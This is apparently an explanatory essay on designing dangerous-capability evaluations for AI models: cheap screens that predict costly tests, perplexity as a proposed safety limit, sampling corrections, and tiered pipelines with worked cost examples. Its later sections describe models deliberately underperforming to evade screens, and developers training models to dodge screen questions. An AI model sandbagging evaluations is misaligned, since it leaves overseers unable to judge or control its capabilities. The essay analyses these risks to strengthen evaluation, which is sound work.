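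Such a test can still predict well as long as the dangerous ability rises with general ability. It will fail for a model whose dangerous ability is out of line with its general ability, such as one trained further on exploiting software flaws. Evaluators can check whether a specialised cheap test is useful by predicting the costly test's score from an index of general ability alone. If the specialised test can't beat that prediction, it isn't worth running.

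The correlation also depends on which models are included. Suppose scores on the cheap and costly tests correlate at 0.90 across models of all sizes, and the leading models' scores on the cheap test have only a quarter of the spread. Among the leading models, the correlation will be about 0.46, even if the same line predicts their scores on the costly test with the same error in points. The correlation falls because that error is large compared with the differences between these models.

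The relation between the cheap test and the costly one can also change shape as models improve. For example, a 32-step attack might succeed only if every step does, while the cheap test perfectly measures the success rate on single steps.

| Success on single steps | Success on the whole attack, if steps are independent |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.001% |
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

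A straight line fitted to the three weakest models predicts a success rate of about 4% for the strongest, which succeeds more than half the time. The cheap test is fine in this example, and an evaluator who knew how the steps combined could have used the right curve. In practice, nobody knows the curve beyond the models tested so far, but evaluators can at least fit it on older models and check whether it predicts the newest ones' results. The cheap test itself becomes the problem when it saturates, because models with the same score on it may then differ greatly on the costly test.

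Researchers were forecasting agent performance from benchmark scores before they tried to replace agent benchmarks. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores in January 2026 would be 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with better elicitation. For Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, it predicted 55% and 66%, and suggested that the gap was smaller because far less effort had gone into eliciting Cybench performance. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) puts GPT-5 above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best model had reached 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit. Both results are within the forecast range for that benchmark.

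But that range is 33 points wide, and its two ends could lead to different decisions. The forecast also didn't account for models using far more computing power during the test, although the paper notes that this could raise scores further. The best estimate for when models would score 90% with good elicitation was around March 2026. The benchmark's faulty tasks may have made that score impossible to achieve, which extrapolating from past scores could not have revealed.

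### PACE

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict scores on four agent benchmarks, using 100 cheap questions for each benchmark. They had results for 14 models and a pool of 44,238 questions from 19 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, planning, coding and images. For each model, they used the results from the other 13 to choose the questions and fit the prediction.

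The method scores each question's relevance as the absolute rank correlation between the 13 models' results on that question and their average scores on the agent benchmark. It then makes two lists of questions, one with the highest relevance and the other with the highest product of relevance and leverage. Leverage measures how much a question contributes to the main patterns of difference between models across the whole pool. A regression on each list predicts the agent score, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the two.

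Because the agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks each, a model's score on them is partly luck. Song and colleagues therefore fitted the regressions to 300 resampled versions of each benchmark. This lowered the average error from 4.6 points to 3.8.

| Agent benchmark | What the agent does | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
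| GAIA | Answers research questions using tools and the web | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs in software | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes bugs that users reported partly with images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Writes tests that expose bugs | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

The predictions for SWE-bench Verified had the smallest average error but ranked the models least accurately. Leading models have similar scores on this benchmark, so guessing the average score of the other 13 models would also come close. The ordinary correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.61, which corresponds to only about 37% of the variation between models. An average error in points should be reported alongside the error of that simple guess.

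At the prices Song and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a full run costs about $595 on SWE-bench Verified and $63 on GAIA. The 100 questions cost about a dollar, roughly 0.2% of the first price and a little over 1% of the second. Predicting equally well from a random subset of the agent tasks cost about 100 times as much as PACE. Even 25 questions gave an average error of 4.0 points. These costs leave out calibration, for which all 14 models had to complete all four agent benchmarks. The researchers took those results from an existing leaderboard, but the runs would have cost around $18,000 at Sonnet 4.5's prices.

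PACE also shows why evaluators have to test predictions on models they left out of the fitting. With 44,238 questions and 13 models, several dozen questions would have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the agent benchmark by chance, even if none were related to it. Lasso, a standard method that selects questions and fits the prediction together, had an average error of 0.5 points on the models used to fit it and 5.7 points on the models left out. Its rank correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.46. PACE's error rose much less, from 2.9 to 3.8 points.

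Of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, a text-only test of repairing software, 63 came from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web pages, and only seven involved writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already handle the coding questions, while the visual ones separated them sharply. That makes the visual questions useful for prediction, but a developer who improved only a model's vision would also raise its predicted score for repairing software.

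According to the paper, the method could fail if a new model has a different architecture or training method from the 14 tested, or if an agent benchmark needs a skill that none of the cheap questions tests. It could also fail if a developer trains a model on the questions. All four agent benchmarks used the same scaffold, so the predictions may not carry over to other scaffolds. Of the 14 models, 11 had a relative from the same developer in the set, so most predictions were for a fairly familiar kind of model.

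Song and colleagues suggest using PACE to rank candidate models, follow a model during training, and decide which models deserve a full run. There is less evidence to support using it for safety decisions, because none of the four benchmarks measures a dangerous ability. If the errors again follow a bell curve, the average error of 3.8 points means that a model's predicted score would have to be almost 8 points below a danger level for its actual score to have less than a 5% chance of being above that level. To make such predictions for simulated network attacks, a team would first need results from a dozen or more models on the full attacks.

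### Perplexity as a shared measure

Perplexity is a much cheaper measure that needs no questions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers use it to compare models and help set common safety limits.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. The software goes through the text one token at a time and records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens, the cross-entropy loss is

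L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens),

and perplexity is exp(L). Log-perplexity and cross-entropy loss are therefore the same number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers already track this loss during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text.

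Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes OpenAI's test text as a fixed snapshot of company code kept out of training. The table gives the values Pachocki connected with particular abilities. The third column is exp(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities OpenAI connects with it |
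|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | over 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgraded model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Results that Pachocki calls groundbreaking |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that OpenAI cannot specify |

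Pachocki's main argument is that perplexity stays informative when other tests no longer are. We would learn little about GPT-2 from modern benchmarks, and GPT-4 largely saturated the benchmarks of GPT-2's time, but the same loss metric can describe both models. He sees pretraining as the source of a model's latent abilities, which prompting and later training bring out. A limit on perplexity would also account for better training methods, which a limit on computing power alone would miss.

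He proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, was a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it alongside other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the statement left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

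The published series contains strong evidence against relying on perplexity alone. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi, that OpenAI's values in the series hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Much of the progress in those years came from training after pretraining and from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 report that found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models. A safety limit based only on perplexity would have missed almost all of the progress in this period.

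Scores from different developers are also hard to compare. Developers train on different data, so a model trained on more code will have a lower loss on OpenAI's test text. They also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200. A model with a loss of 0.8 per token using the first tokenizer predicts the whole text as well as a model with a loss of 1.0 per token using the second, since 250 × 0.8 = 200 × 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, and by ln 2 to convert to bits, gives 0.29 bits per byte for both.

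Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested bits per byte for this reason. Microsoft did not need it for its comparison, because it had OpenAI's permission to use the same test text and already used the same tokenizer. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, which Suleyman said was in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. So developers can compare scores if they cooperate. Bits per byte would not remove the effect of different training data, though, and outsiders cannot check scores on a company's private code, as InfoCom notes. Scores within OpenAI's own series may not be comparable either, because OpenAI changed tokenizers after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for that.

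Perplexity rewards confidence as well as accuracy. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 51% always ranks the correct token first, and its loss is 0.67. Another model gives the correct token 99% in four cases out of five and 20% in the fifth, where it prefers a wrong token. Its loss is only 0.33, although it is wrong a fifth of the time. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical proof to argue that perplexity may be unsuitable for choosing between models. This is a reason not to read much into small differences, but it does not refute a broad link between loss and ability across generations of models.

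Pachocki acknowledged many of these problems. Mint's *Explained* lists his caveats: scores are hard to compare between developers, perplexity does not directly correspond to any task people care about, and reasoning before answering can greatly increase ability without lowering perplexity. He also said that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss possible on this text. If it is 0.3, going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes a fifth of the avoidable loss, but if it is 0.6, the same step removes half. He expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger increases in ability as models approach the floor, so equal drops in perplexity would not mean equal increases in risk.

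Perplexity has not yet met the standard of the procedure above. OpenAI matched abilities to values after the models existed, in a single series from one developer, while everything else about the models was also improving. The prediction of new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 is hard to refute because it doesn't specify which abilities. For now, perplexity is probably most useful in evaluation as a warning within one developer's series. If a new base model has a much lower loss than any model used to calibrate the cheap tests, their predictions for it are extrapolations, and the developer has a reason to run costly tests.

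### Correcting many cheap runs with a few costly ones

Evaluators who can afford some costly measurements on the model itself can apply the cheap measure to every item and the costly one to a random sample, then use the sample to correct the cheap result. With this method, which statisticians call two-phase sampling, they don't have to rely on a relation fitted to other models.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts from one agent. A language model grades all of them for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100, and experts grade 20 that the evaluator picked at random. The corrected estimate of the experts' average is

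experts' average on the 20 + b × (model's average on all 1,000 − model's average on the 20),

where b is the slope of the line relating the experts' grades to the model's. If the experts average 41 on the sample, the model averages 34 on the same transcripts and 30 on all 1,000, and b is 0.8, the estimate is 41 + 0.8 × (30 − 34) = 37.8. The sample happened to contain worse transcripts than usual, and the cheap grades make it possible to correct for that.

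The variance of the estimate is approximately

s² × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N],

where s² is the variance of the costly score, r its correlation with the cheap score, n the number of costly runs and N the number of cheap runs. Using the costly runs alone would give s²/n. Dividing s² by the new variance therefore gives the number of costly runs that would have been equally precise, shown here for n = 20 and N = 1,000.

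| Correlation between cheap and costly scores | The 20 costly runs are worth about |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 26 |
| 0.8 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 97 |

More cheap runs would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number would only make the 20 costly runs as informative as 56 costly runs alone, up from 54, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from what the cheap score doesn't explain. Whether the design saves money depends on the prices and the correlation. If an expert's reading costs $50 and an automatic grade costs 10 cents, 1,000 automatic grades cost as much as two readings. At a correlation of 0.8 they are worth 34 additional readings, but at 0.3 they are worth only about two.

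Prediction-powered inference is a newer form of the same idea, designed for when a machine-learning model supplies the cheap measurements. Its basic version sets b to 1, so it takes the model's average on all the transcripts and adds the average gap between experts and model on the sample, which here gives 30 + (41 − 34) = 37. This is simple, but with a poor grader the estimate can be less precise than one from the expert readings alone. With a correlation of 0.3 and equal spread in both sets of grades, using the 20 expert readings this way would be only about as precise as using 14 on their own. Versions that estimate b from the data avoid most of this loss, though with 20 readings the estimate of b is rough.

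Evaluators have to measure the formula's correlation across the items they are sampling, which here are transcripts of one agent. PACE's correlation of about 0.8 is across models, so it doesn't show how well a cheap test's score separates one agent's good transcripts from its bad ones. The sample also has to be random. If experts read only the transcripts that look worst, the correction will be wrong unless the evaluator weights each one to account for how likely it was to be chosen.

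When misbehaviour is rare, it is worth selecting some transcripts deliberately. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of transcripts, a random sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing no misbehaviour. Suppose the grading model flags 50 of the 1,000 transcripts, and experts read ten of the flagged ones and ten of the others. Each flagged transcript they read represents five, and each unflagged one represents 95. If six of the flagged transcripts contain real cases and none of the unflagged ones do, the estimate is 30 cases in total. But finding no misbehaviour in ten unflagged transcripts is compatible with a rate of up to 26% among all the unflagged ones, or nearly 250 missed cases. Even if experts read 98 unflagged transcripts and found none, the result would be compatible with about 28 missed cases, nearly as many as the estimated total.

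## Designing a tiered pipeline: thresholds, missed cases and cost

In a tiered pipeline, every model takes a cheap test, called the screen. Models that meet a condition set in advance then take a more expensive test that measures something closer to the actual harm. The screen will sometimes clear a dangerous model, and the pipeline is designed to keep such misses rare within the evaluator's budget.

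The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a common sequence. Developers first compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of earlier models whose risk they have already assessed. If the comparison is inconclusive, they test whether the model removes a particular bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. If they find no remaining bottleneck, they simulate a large part of the threat, for example in a trial with novices. Comparing scores takes days, and bottleneck tests take a few days to a couple of weeks. The Forum thinks simulations may take too many resources to run on every model.

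### Choosing the screen

Like any evaluation, a pipeline starts from a decision, such as whether a model needs extra safeguards against helping novices make biological weapons. The deep test is the one that comes closest to answering that question, and the screen only has to predict the deep test's result.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, recommends working backwards from the hardest test that evaluators could run in practice, which he calls a "limit eval". In his example, the model guides an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Evaluators then look for cheaper tests of skills that the limit eval requires. A model that lacks a required skill should fail the limit eval too, so a low score on such a test is much stronger evidence of safety than a low score on a test that is merely about the same subject. Apollo Research's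 *All Governances Papers* arranges these precursor skills on a gradient from basic abilities to ones close to a danger threshold, so developers can choose how early the screen should react.

A low score is reassuring only if the harm requires the skill being tested. The Forum warns that even then, an attacker could combine a model that has good ideas with another that is good at carrying them out, although each fails a test that the other would pass.

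Barnett and Thiergart warn that one improvement in training could produce a dangerous ability and its prerequisite skills at once, though developers hope to see the skills well before the ability. This is a strong argument against using a clean screening result today to predict that the next model will be safe. It matters less for a finished model, because the screen still detects a prerequisite skill that appeared together with the dangerous ability.

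A developer can screen models with several cheap tests together. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, clears a model only if it scores below the threshold on every listed benchmark. Suppose three tests each catch 80% of dangerous models and clear 90% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, at least one of the three will flag 99% of the dangerous models, and all three will clear 73% of the harmless ones. The gain in dangerous models caught is smaller if the tests tend to miss the same ones.

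*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) applies a similar rule to levels of access, placing a system in the highest tier that any measure indicates. Training compute can raise a model's tier but not lower it. One reason for this caution, given in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), is that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general benchmarks. METR's template therefore sends any model with special training on chemical or biological data to the next stage, whatever its scores.

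### Setting the indicative threshold

The indicative threshold is the score on the screen, set in advance, that signals that a model may have reached the danger level. Lowering it raises sensitivity, the share of dangerous models that the screen flags, but reduces specificity, the share of harmless models that it clears.

Screening for danger favours sensitivity because the deep test can correct a false alarm, while nobody has a reason to retest a dangerous model the screen has cleared. The Forum accordingly says that developers may prefer to send too many models to the deep test rather than too few.

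A rule from manufacturing shows how far to take this. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses it for approving a production process that might fail. Applied to models, it says to clear one only if its probability of being dangerous is at most

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a false alarm costs $200,000 and a miss costs $20 million, the limit is about 1%. Nobody knows the cost of a miss, and $20 million may be far too low. Karnofsky looks for abilities that could lead to more than $10 billion in damage. A 1% chance of $10 billion in damage is an expected loss of $100 million, which lowers the limit to 0.2%. The cost of a false alarm should also include any delay to the release, which raises the limit.

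To turn this into a score, evaluators can subtract two margins from the danger level, one for the screen's prediction error and one for progress before the next test. If the danger level is 50% on the deep test, the error margin is 8 points and the expected gain before the next test is 10 points, every model with a predicted score above 32% goes on to the deep test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes margins for progress measured in months or in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. METR's template sets its thresholds well below the scores of both human experts and leading models. For ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, it lists 79% for human experts and 57% for GPT-4o, so the threshold would be well under 57%.

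*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), like the AI Security Institute, recommends setting the threshold before seeing the results. But the Forum points out that evaluators often discover faults in a test only when they run it. A strict ban on changes would therefore be unwise, but evaluators can record each change and the reason for it before they see how it affects the outcome.

### An invented example

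Suppose a developer has 40 model versions to assess in a year. The screen costs $500 per version and the deep test costs $200,000. These prices are invented but plausible. *EarlyEval* (2026) found that one pass of an agent benchmark costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, and $200,000 is about a tenth of METR's estimate of the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial. Suppose also that the screen has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 and, for now, that the deep test makes no mistakes.

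If π is the share of versions that are dangerous, the screen flags a share

f = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity),

and the average cost per version is $500 + f × $200,000. The table gives the expected results for two values of π.

| | 4 of 40 dangerous | 32 of 40 dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous versions flagged | 3.8 | 30.4 |
| Harmless versions flagged | 10.8 | 2.4 |
| Deep tests needed | 14.6 | 32.8 |
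| Total cost | $2.94 million | $6.58 million |
| Saving compared with deep-testing all 40 ($8 million) | $5.06 million | $1.42 million |
| Versions cleared | 25.4 | 7.2 |
| Dangerous versions among those cleared | 0.2 (0.8%) | 1.6 (22%) |
| Saving for each dangerous version missed | $25 million | $0.9 million |

The same screen is worth its cost in the first column but not in the second. A screen saves money only on the models it clears, so the share of harmless models limits the saving. In the second case, even a perfect screen would send on 32 versions, at a cost of $6.42 million. The actual screen also misses 5% of a much larger number of dangerous versions and clears few harmless ones, so a cleared version is more likely to be dangerous. As Gass (2020) points out for tropical diseases in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, how common a condition is doesn't change a test's sensitivity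 or specificity, but it changes what a negative result means.

A screen therefore saves the least and gives the most misleading results once models are near the danger level. The table probably understates this problem because it assumes the screen is equally accurate in both columns. Models close to the danger level are the hardest to classify, and a screen that easily catches a model far above it may often miss one just over it. The averages also don't show that misses can cluster. If the four dangerous versions come from one base model and the screen has the same blind spot for each, it may miss all four.

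Cheap screens in other software show the same limit on savings. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) tested small models that decide whether a large model needs to run. On one task, a perfect screen could have avoided at most 58% of the large model's runs. Two real screens, set to miss 5% of the cases that needed the large model, avoided 8% and 20% of runs. In a two-tier safety review, the screen saved only 4.3% after counting its own cost, and at one threshold the two tiers together cost 4.7% more than the reviewer alone.

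Screens work best when they cost almost nothing and clear nearly everything. *SkillSieve* (2026) describes a system that looks for malicious add-ons for AI agents. Its first layer costs close to nothing and sent only 6,871 of 49,592 add-ons on to language models. With three tiers, the expected cost per item is

c₁ + p₂(c₂ + p₃ × c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the prices of the tiers, p₂ is the share of items that reach the second tier, and p₃ is the share of those that reach the third. With 14% going on and an average of 4 cents for the later tiers, an item costs about 0.6 cents.

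### When both tests must flag a model

Deep tests also miss dangerous models. If the developer adds safeguards only when both tests flag a model, and the tests' errors are independent, the pipeline's sensitivity is the product of the two tests' sensitivities. In Gass's example, the first test catches 95% of cases and the second catches 80%, so together they catch 76% and miss 24%.

Of the four dangerous versions in the invented example, the screen would miss 0.2 on average and this deep test would wrongly clear another 0.76. Even a screen that caught all four would only reduce the overall miss rate from 24% to 20%. The developer would gain more from better elicitation in the deep test than from a lower threshold on the screen.

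The calculation changes if the two tests tend to miss the same models. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives the formula

combined sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂ + covariance,

where Se₁ and Se₂ are the two tests' sensitivities and the covariance measures how far their results coincide among true cases. With sensitivities of 0.95 and 0.80, the covariance can be at most 0.04. The pipeline then catches 80% and misses 20%. Coinciding errors thus reduce the overall miss rate slightly, because the models that the screen misses are ones that the deep test would have cleared anyway.

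Correlated errors also make missed cases much harder to discover. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests' errors coincide, the second test is less sensitive among cases that the first one cleared. If the errors were independent, running the deep test on cleared models would catch 80% of the screen's misses. In the extreme case, it would catch none, and the screen would look perfect even though it had cleared a fifth of dangerous models. Errors can coincide in this way when both tiers use the same weak scaffold, or when a model refuses the task in both.

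A developer can avoid the added misses by putting safeguards on every model that the screen flags and keeping them whatever the deep test finds. The miss rate then stays at 5%, but about 11 harmless versions in the first column get safeguards they don't need. The Forum reports a milder form of this, where developers add safeguards early and finish the detailed tests during a limited release.

### The price of a lower threshold and of random checks

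Suppose the developer can either lower the threshold, which raises the screen's sensitivity to 0.99 and reduces its specificity to 0.50, or keep the old threshold and deep-test five versions chosen at random from those the screen cleared. The table compares the expected results, again assuming the deep test is always correct.

| Option | Cost, 4 of 40 dangerous | Dangerous versions missed | Cost, 32 of 40 dangerous | Dangerous versions missed |
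|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | $2.94 million | 0.20 | $6.58 million | 1.60 |
| Lower threshold | $4.41 million | 0.04 | $7.16 million | 0.32 |
| Original threshold, 5 random checks | $3.94 million | 0.16 | $7.58 million | 0.49 |
| Deep tests for all | $8 million | 0 | $8 million | 0 |

The lower threshold costs about $9 million for each additional dangerous version it catches when few versions are dangerous, and about $450,000 when many are. If missing a dangerous version costs $20 million, the lower threshold is worth using in both cases.

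Random checks show how well the screen works, though they are a poor way to catch individual models. A developer that deep-tests only flagged models can count the screen's false alarms but not its misses. *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors confirm positive screening results with a better test but usually leave negative results unverified.

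Five random checks would find at least one dangerous version about 72% of the time in the second case, but only 4% of the time in the first. Random checks can expose a bad screen quickly, but confirming a good one takes far longer. If five checks among 25 cleared versions found nothing dangerous, as many as ten of the 25 could still be dangerous at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 10% across a long series of releases would take 29 checks, all finding nothing dangerous, at a cost of $5.8 million. Developers could share that cost by pooling results, provided they use the same screen and threshold. Someone outside the development team should draw the sample, so that it isn't made up of the models that are easiest to test.

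*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) measured the trade-off between missed cases and cost when a language model selected papers for medical reviews. The model found 81% of the relevant papers when it screened abstracts before reading full papers. It found 89% when it read every paper in full, but this took 2.3 times as long and raised the cost of extracting the text from $37 to $303. When people screened the abstracts instead, the figure was 92%, so improving the first stage helped more than removing it. However, human reviewers had also decided which papers counted as relevant, which probably raised the 92% figure.

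### Triggers and decision-makers

A score above the threshold should not be the only reason for a deep test. The Forum's report and METR's template suggest several others:

- The model improves on its predecessor by more than an amount fixed beforehand, even if it still seems far from the danger level.
- It scores much lower than expected, which may mean that the test is faulty or that the model is underperforming on purpose.
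- It gains a new kind of ability that the screen doesn't cover, such as working with images from a laboratory.
- Its training used at least four times as much effective compute as that of the last model to have a deep test.
- Six months have passed since the last deep test, during which prompts, tools and further training may have improved.

The Forum recommends separating the people who run the tests from those who decide what to do about the results. The decision-maker should have the authority to stop a release and formal responsibility for the risk that remains. In METR's template, a named person makes sure the tests happen, and a committee and an outside organisation review the report and determine which dangerous abilities it rules out. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also proposes testing whether decision-makers understand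 the purpose of the decision and the consequences of getting it wrong.

These people should judge the deep test's results, but it works best if the screen triggers the deep test automatically. If a manager has to approve each deep test, people will argue about whether each flagged model's score matters, just when the pressure to release is greatest. Anyone who wants to skip a deep test should have to give a signed, written reason.

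### How a pipeline fails

Once the screen decides which models face a long delay, a developer has a reason to keep scores below the threshold. It could train a model to refuse or forget the kind of question in the screen, without removing the ability that the deep test measures. The screen would then be much less sensitive than when evaluators calibrated it on older models. Keeping questions private, replacing them regularly and testing a version of the model without refusal training make this harder. Random checks can reveal it afterwards.

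A threshold can also go out of date while the screen and the model stay the same. Suppose the threshold on a question set is 40%, a score that once corresponded to 30% on a multi-step attack, and the danger level on the attack is 50%. A new scaffold then raises the same model to 50% on the attack without changing its score on the questions, so the threshold is now too high. Better scaffolding once took GPT-4 Turbo from 5% to 71% on a set of software flaws, so a 20-point gain is plausible. The Forum suggests leaving room for better techniques and giving each result an expiry date. Evaluators should also rerun the deep test on a few older models with the new tools and use the results to reset the threshold.

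Deliberate underperformance is especially damaging in a tiered design because a model only has to score low on the cheapest test to avoid the others. If one of the four dangerous versions in the example did this, the screen would miss an average of 1.15 dangerous versions instead of 0.2, and 4.4% of cleared versions would be dangerous instead of 0.8%. Random deep tests would help only if the model couldn't hide its ability on them too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* observes that if a model can underperform on purpose, every statement about its ability contains an error that nobody can measure. The paper's example handles this with safeguards that don't depend on how capable the model is.

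Further training on the task can sometimes bring out a hidden ability. Barnett and Thiergart note that this requires examples of the right behaviour, which do not exist for attacks that no one has thought of. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists methods of detecting suppressed abilities that use few resources among the aims for further research, so developers cannot yet assume that their screen will find these abilities.

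The second tier can also be too slow. If a deep test occupies one team for two weeks, the 14.6 tests in the first column take 29 weeks, which fits within a year, but the 32.8 tests in the second take 66. A queue forms just as the models become more dangerous, and the developer has to delay releases, hire another team or cut the tests short. According to a New York Times report relayed by the Russian outlet MK, OpenAI's managers demanded faster testing to meet planned release dates after two employees had warned that the company was not controlling tests of its new models closely enough. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often receive little time and limited access to the model and information about it. If rushing cuts a deep test's sensitivity from 80% to 50%, the whole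 pipeline catches fewer than half of the dangerous models.

Developers sometimes accept a delay. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays a company statement that new safety requirements could slow releases. A pipeline should not have to rely on developers making such decisions under pressure. METR's template has developers forecast when their models will reach the thresholds, which gives them time to book specialists and equipment. If a developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the deep evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, the template's default is that it stops further frontier development until it can.

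### Cheap tests as an excuse

Critics can object that tiers give developers a respectable reason not to run deep tests. A company can run a few question sets, announce that the model stayed below the threshold, and never build the second tier. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the related complaint that, especially in biology and cybersecurity, developers usually fail to explain why their published results, which often look strong, show that a model is safe. Karnofsky thinks easy tests were adequate for the models of 2024, since a model that failed them was far from dangerous, but he expected the tests to stop providing reassurance as models improved.

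Even without a screen, developers could rarely afford deep tests for every model. A developer with the budget for 15 deep tests would still have to choose which of 40 versions get them, and might choose by release date or commercial importance. A screen at least directs the tests to the versions most likely to be dangerous. If the threshold is written down, outsiders can also see when the developer has ignored it.

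This reply holds only if the deep test exists and works. A developer that has never run the deep test can only guess at the screen's sensitivity. Before relying on a screen, a developer should have run the deep test on several models, have the staff and equipment ready to test the next one, and publish how many flagged models received the deep test. A score below the threshold then supports the narrow claim that a deep test isn't needed yet.

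### When to skip the screen

The developer can also use the rule for clearing a model to decide when to abandon the screen. If the developer allows at most 1% of cleared versions to be dangerous, the original screen in the example is acceptable when four of the 40 versions are dangerous. With five, the share rises slightly above 1%, and the developer should lower the threshold or stop using the screen. The lower threshold remains acceptable with up to 13 dangerous versions.

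Developers don't know how many versions are dangerous, but they can see how often a deep test confirms the screen's warning. In the example, deep tests confirm 26% of warnings when four of the 40 versions are dangerous, and 93% when 32 are. The original screen reaches its limit when about 31% of warnings are confirmed. A developer can calculate this limit from its own prices and error rates, and deep-test every version once the confirmation rate rises above it.

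Some models should go straight to the deep test regardless of the figures. These include models that differ greatly from those used to calibrate the screen, models that show signs of hiding their ability, and direct successors of a model already above the danger level. Models should also skip the screen when it is saturated, because it can no longer distinguish between them.

If the 40 versions come from eight base models, the developer could cover them all by deep-testing only the most capable version of each model. This would cost $1.6 million, much less than the $6.58 million for the screened pipeline. The developer would have to show that the other versions are no more dangerous than the tested version of the same model. The Forum considers methods for making this comparison unreliable so far, so the developer should leave a wide safety margin.

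Another test of a model's ability adds little when the model is almost certainly above the danger level. Karnofsky argues that once a model does well on the hardest practical test, developers should assume that it probably has the dangerous ability and act accordingly. They can assume the same about its successors and spend the $200,000 on testing whether the safeguards work.

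## How developers and regulators arrange their tiers

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a two-tier pipeline company policy. The first tier, Scalable Evaluations, consists of automated tests of proxies. The second, Deep Dives, can include expert red-teaming, studies by outside groups and laboratory trials. OpenAI said it adopted both because it was releasing better models more often and wanted tests that could keep up, along with periodic deeper studies to check those tests.

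### OpenAI's two tiers

The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of risk. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

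OpenAI runs its Scalable Evaluations on every covered model before release, and each evaluation has an indicative threshold. It aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the strongest settings and the best available scaffolds. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

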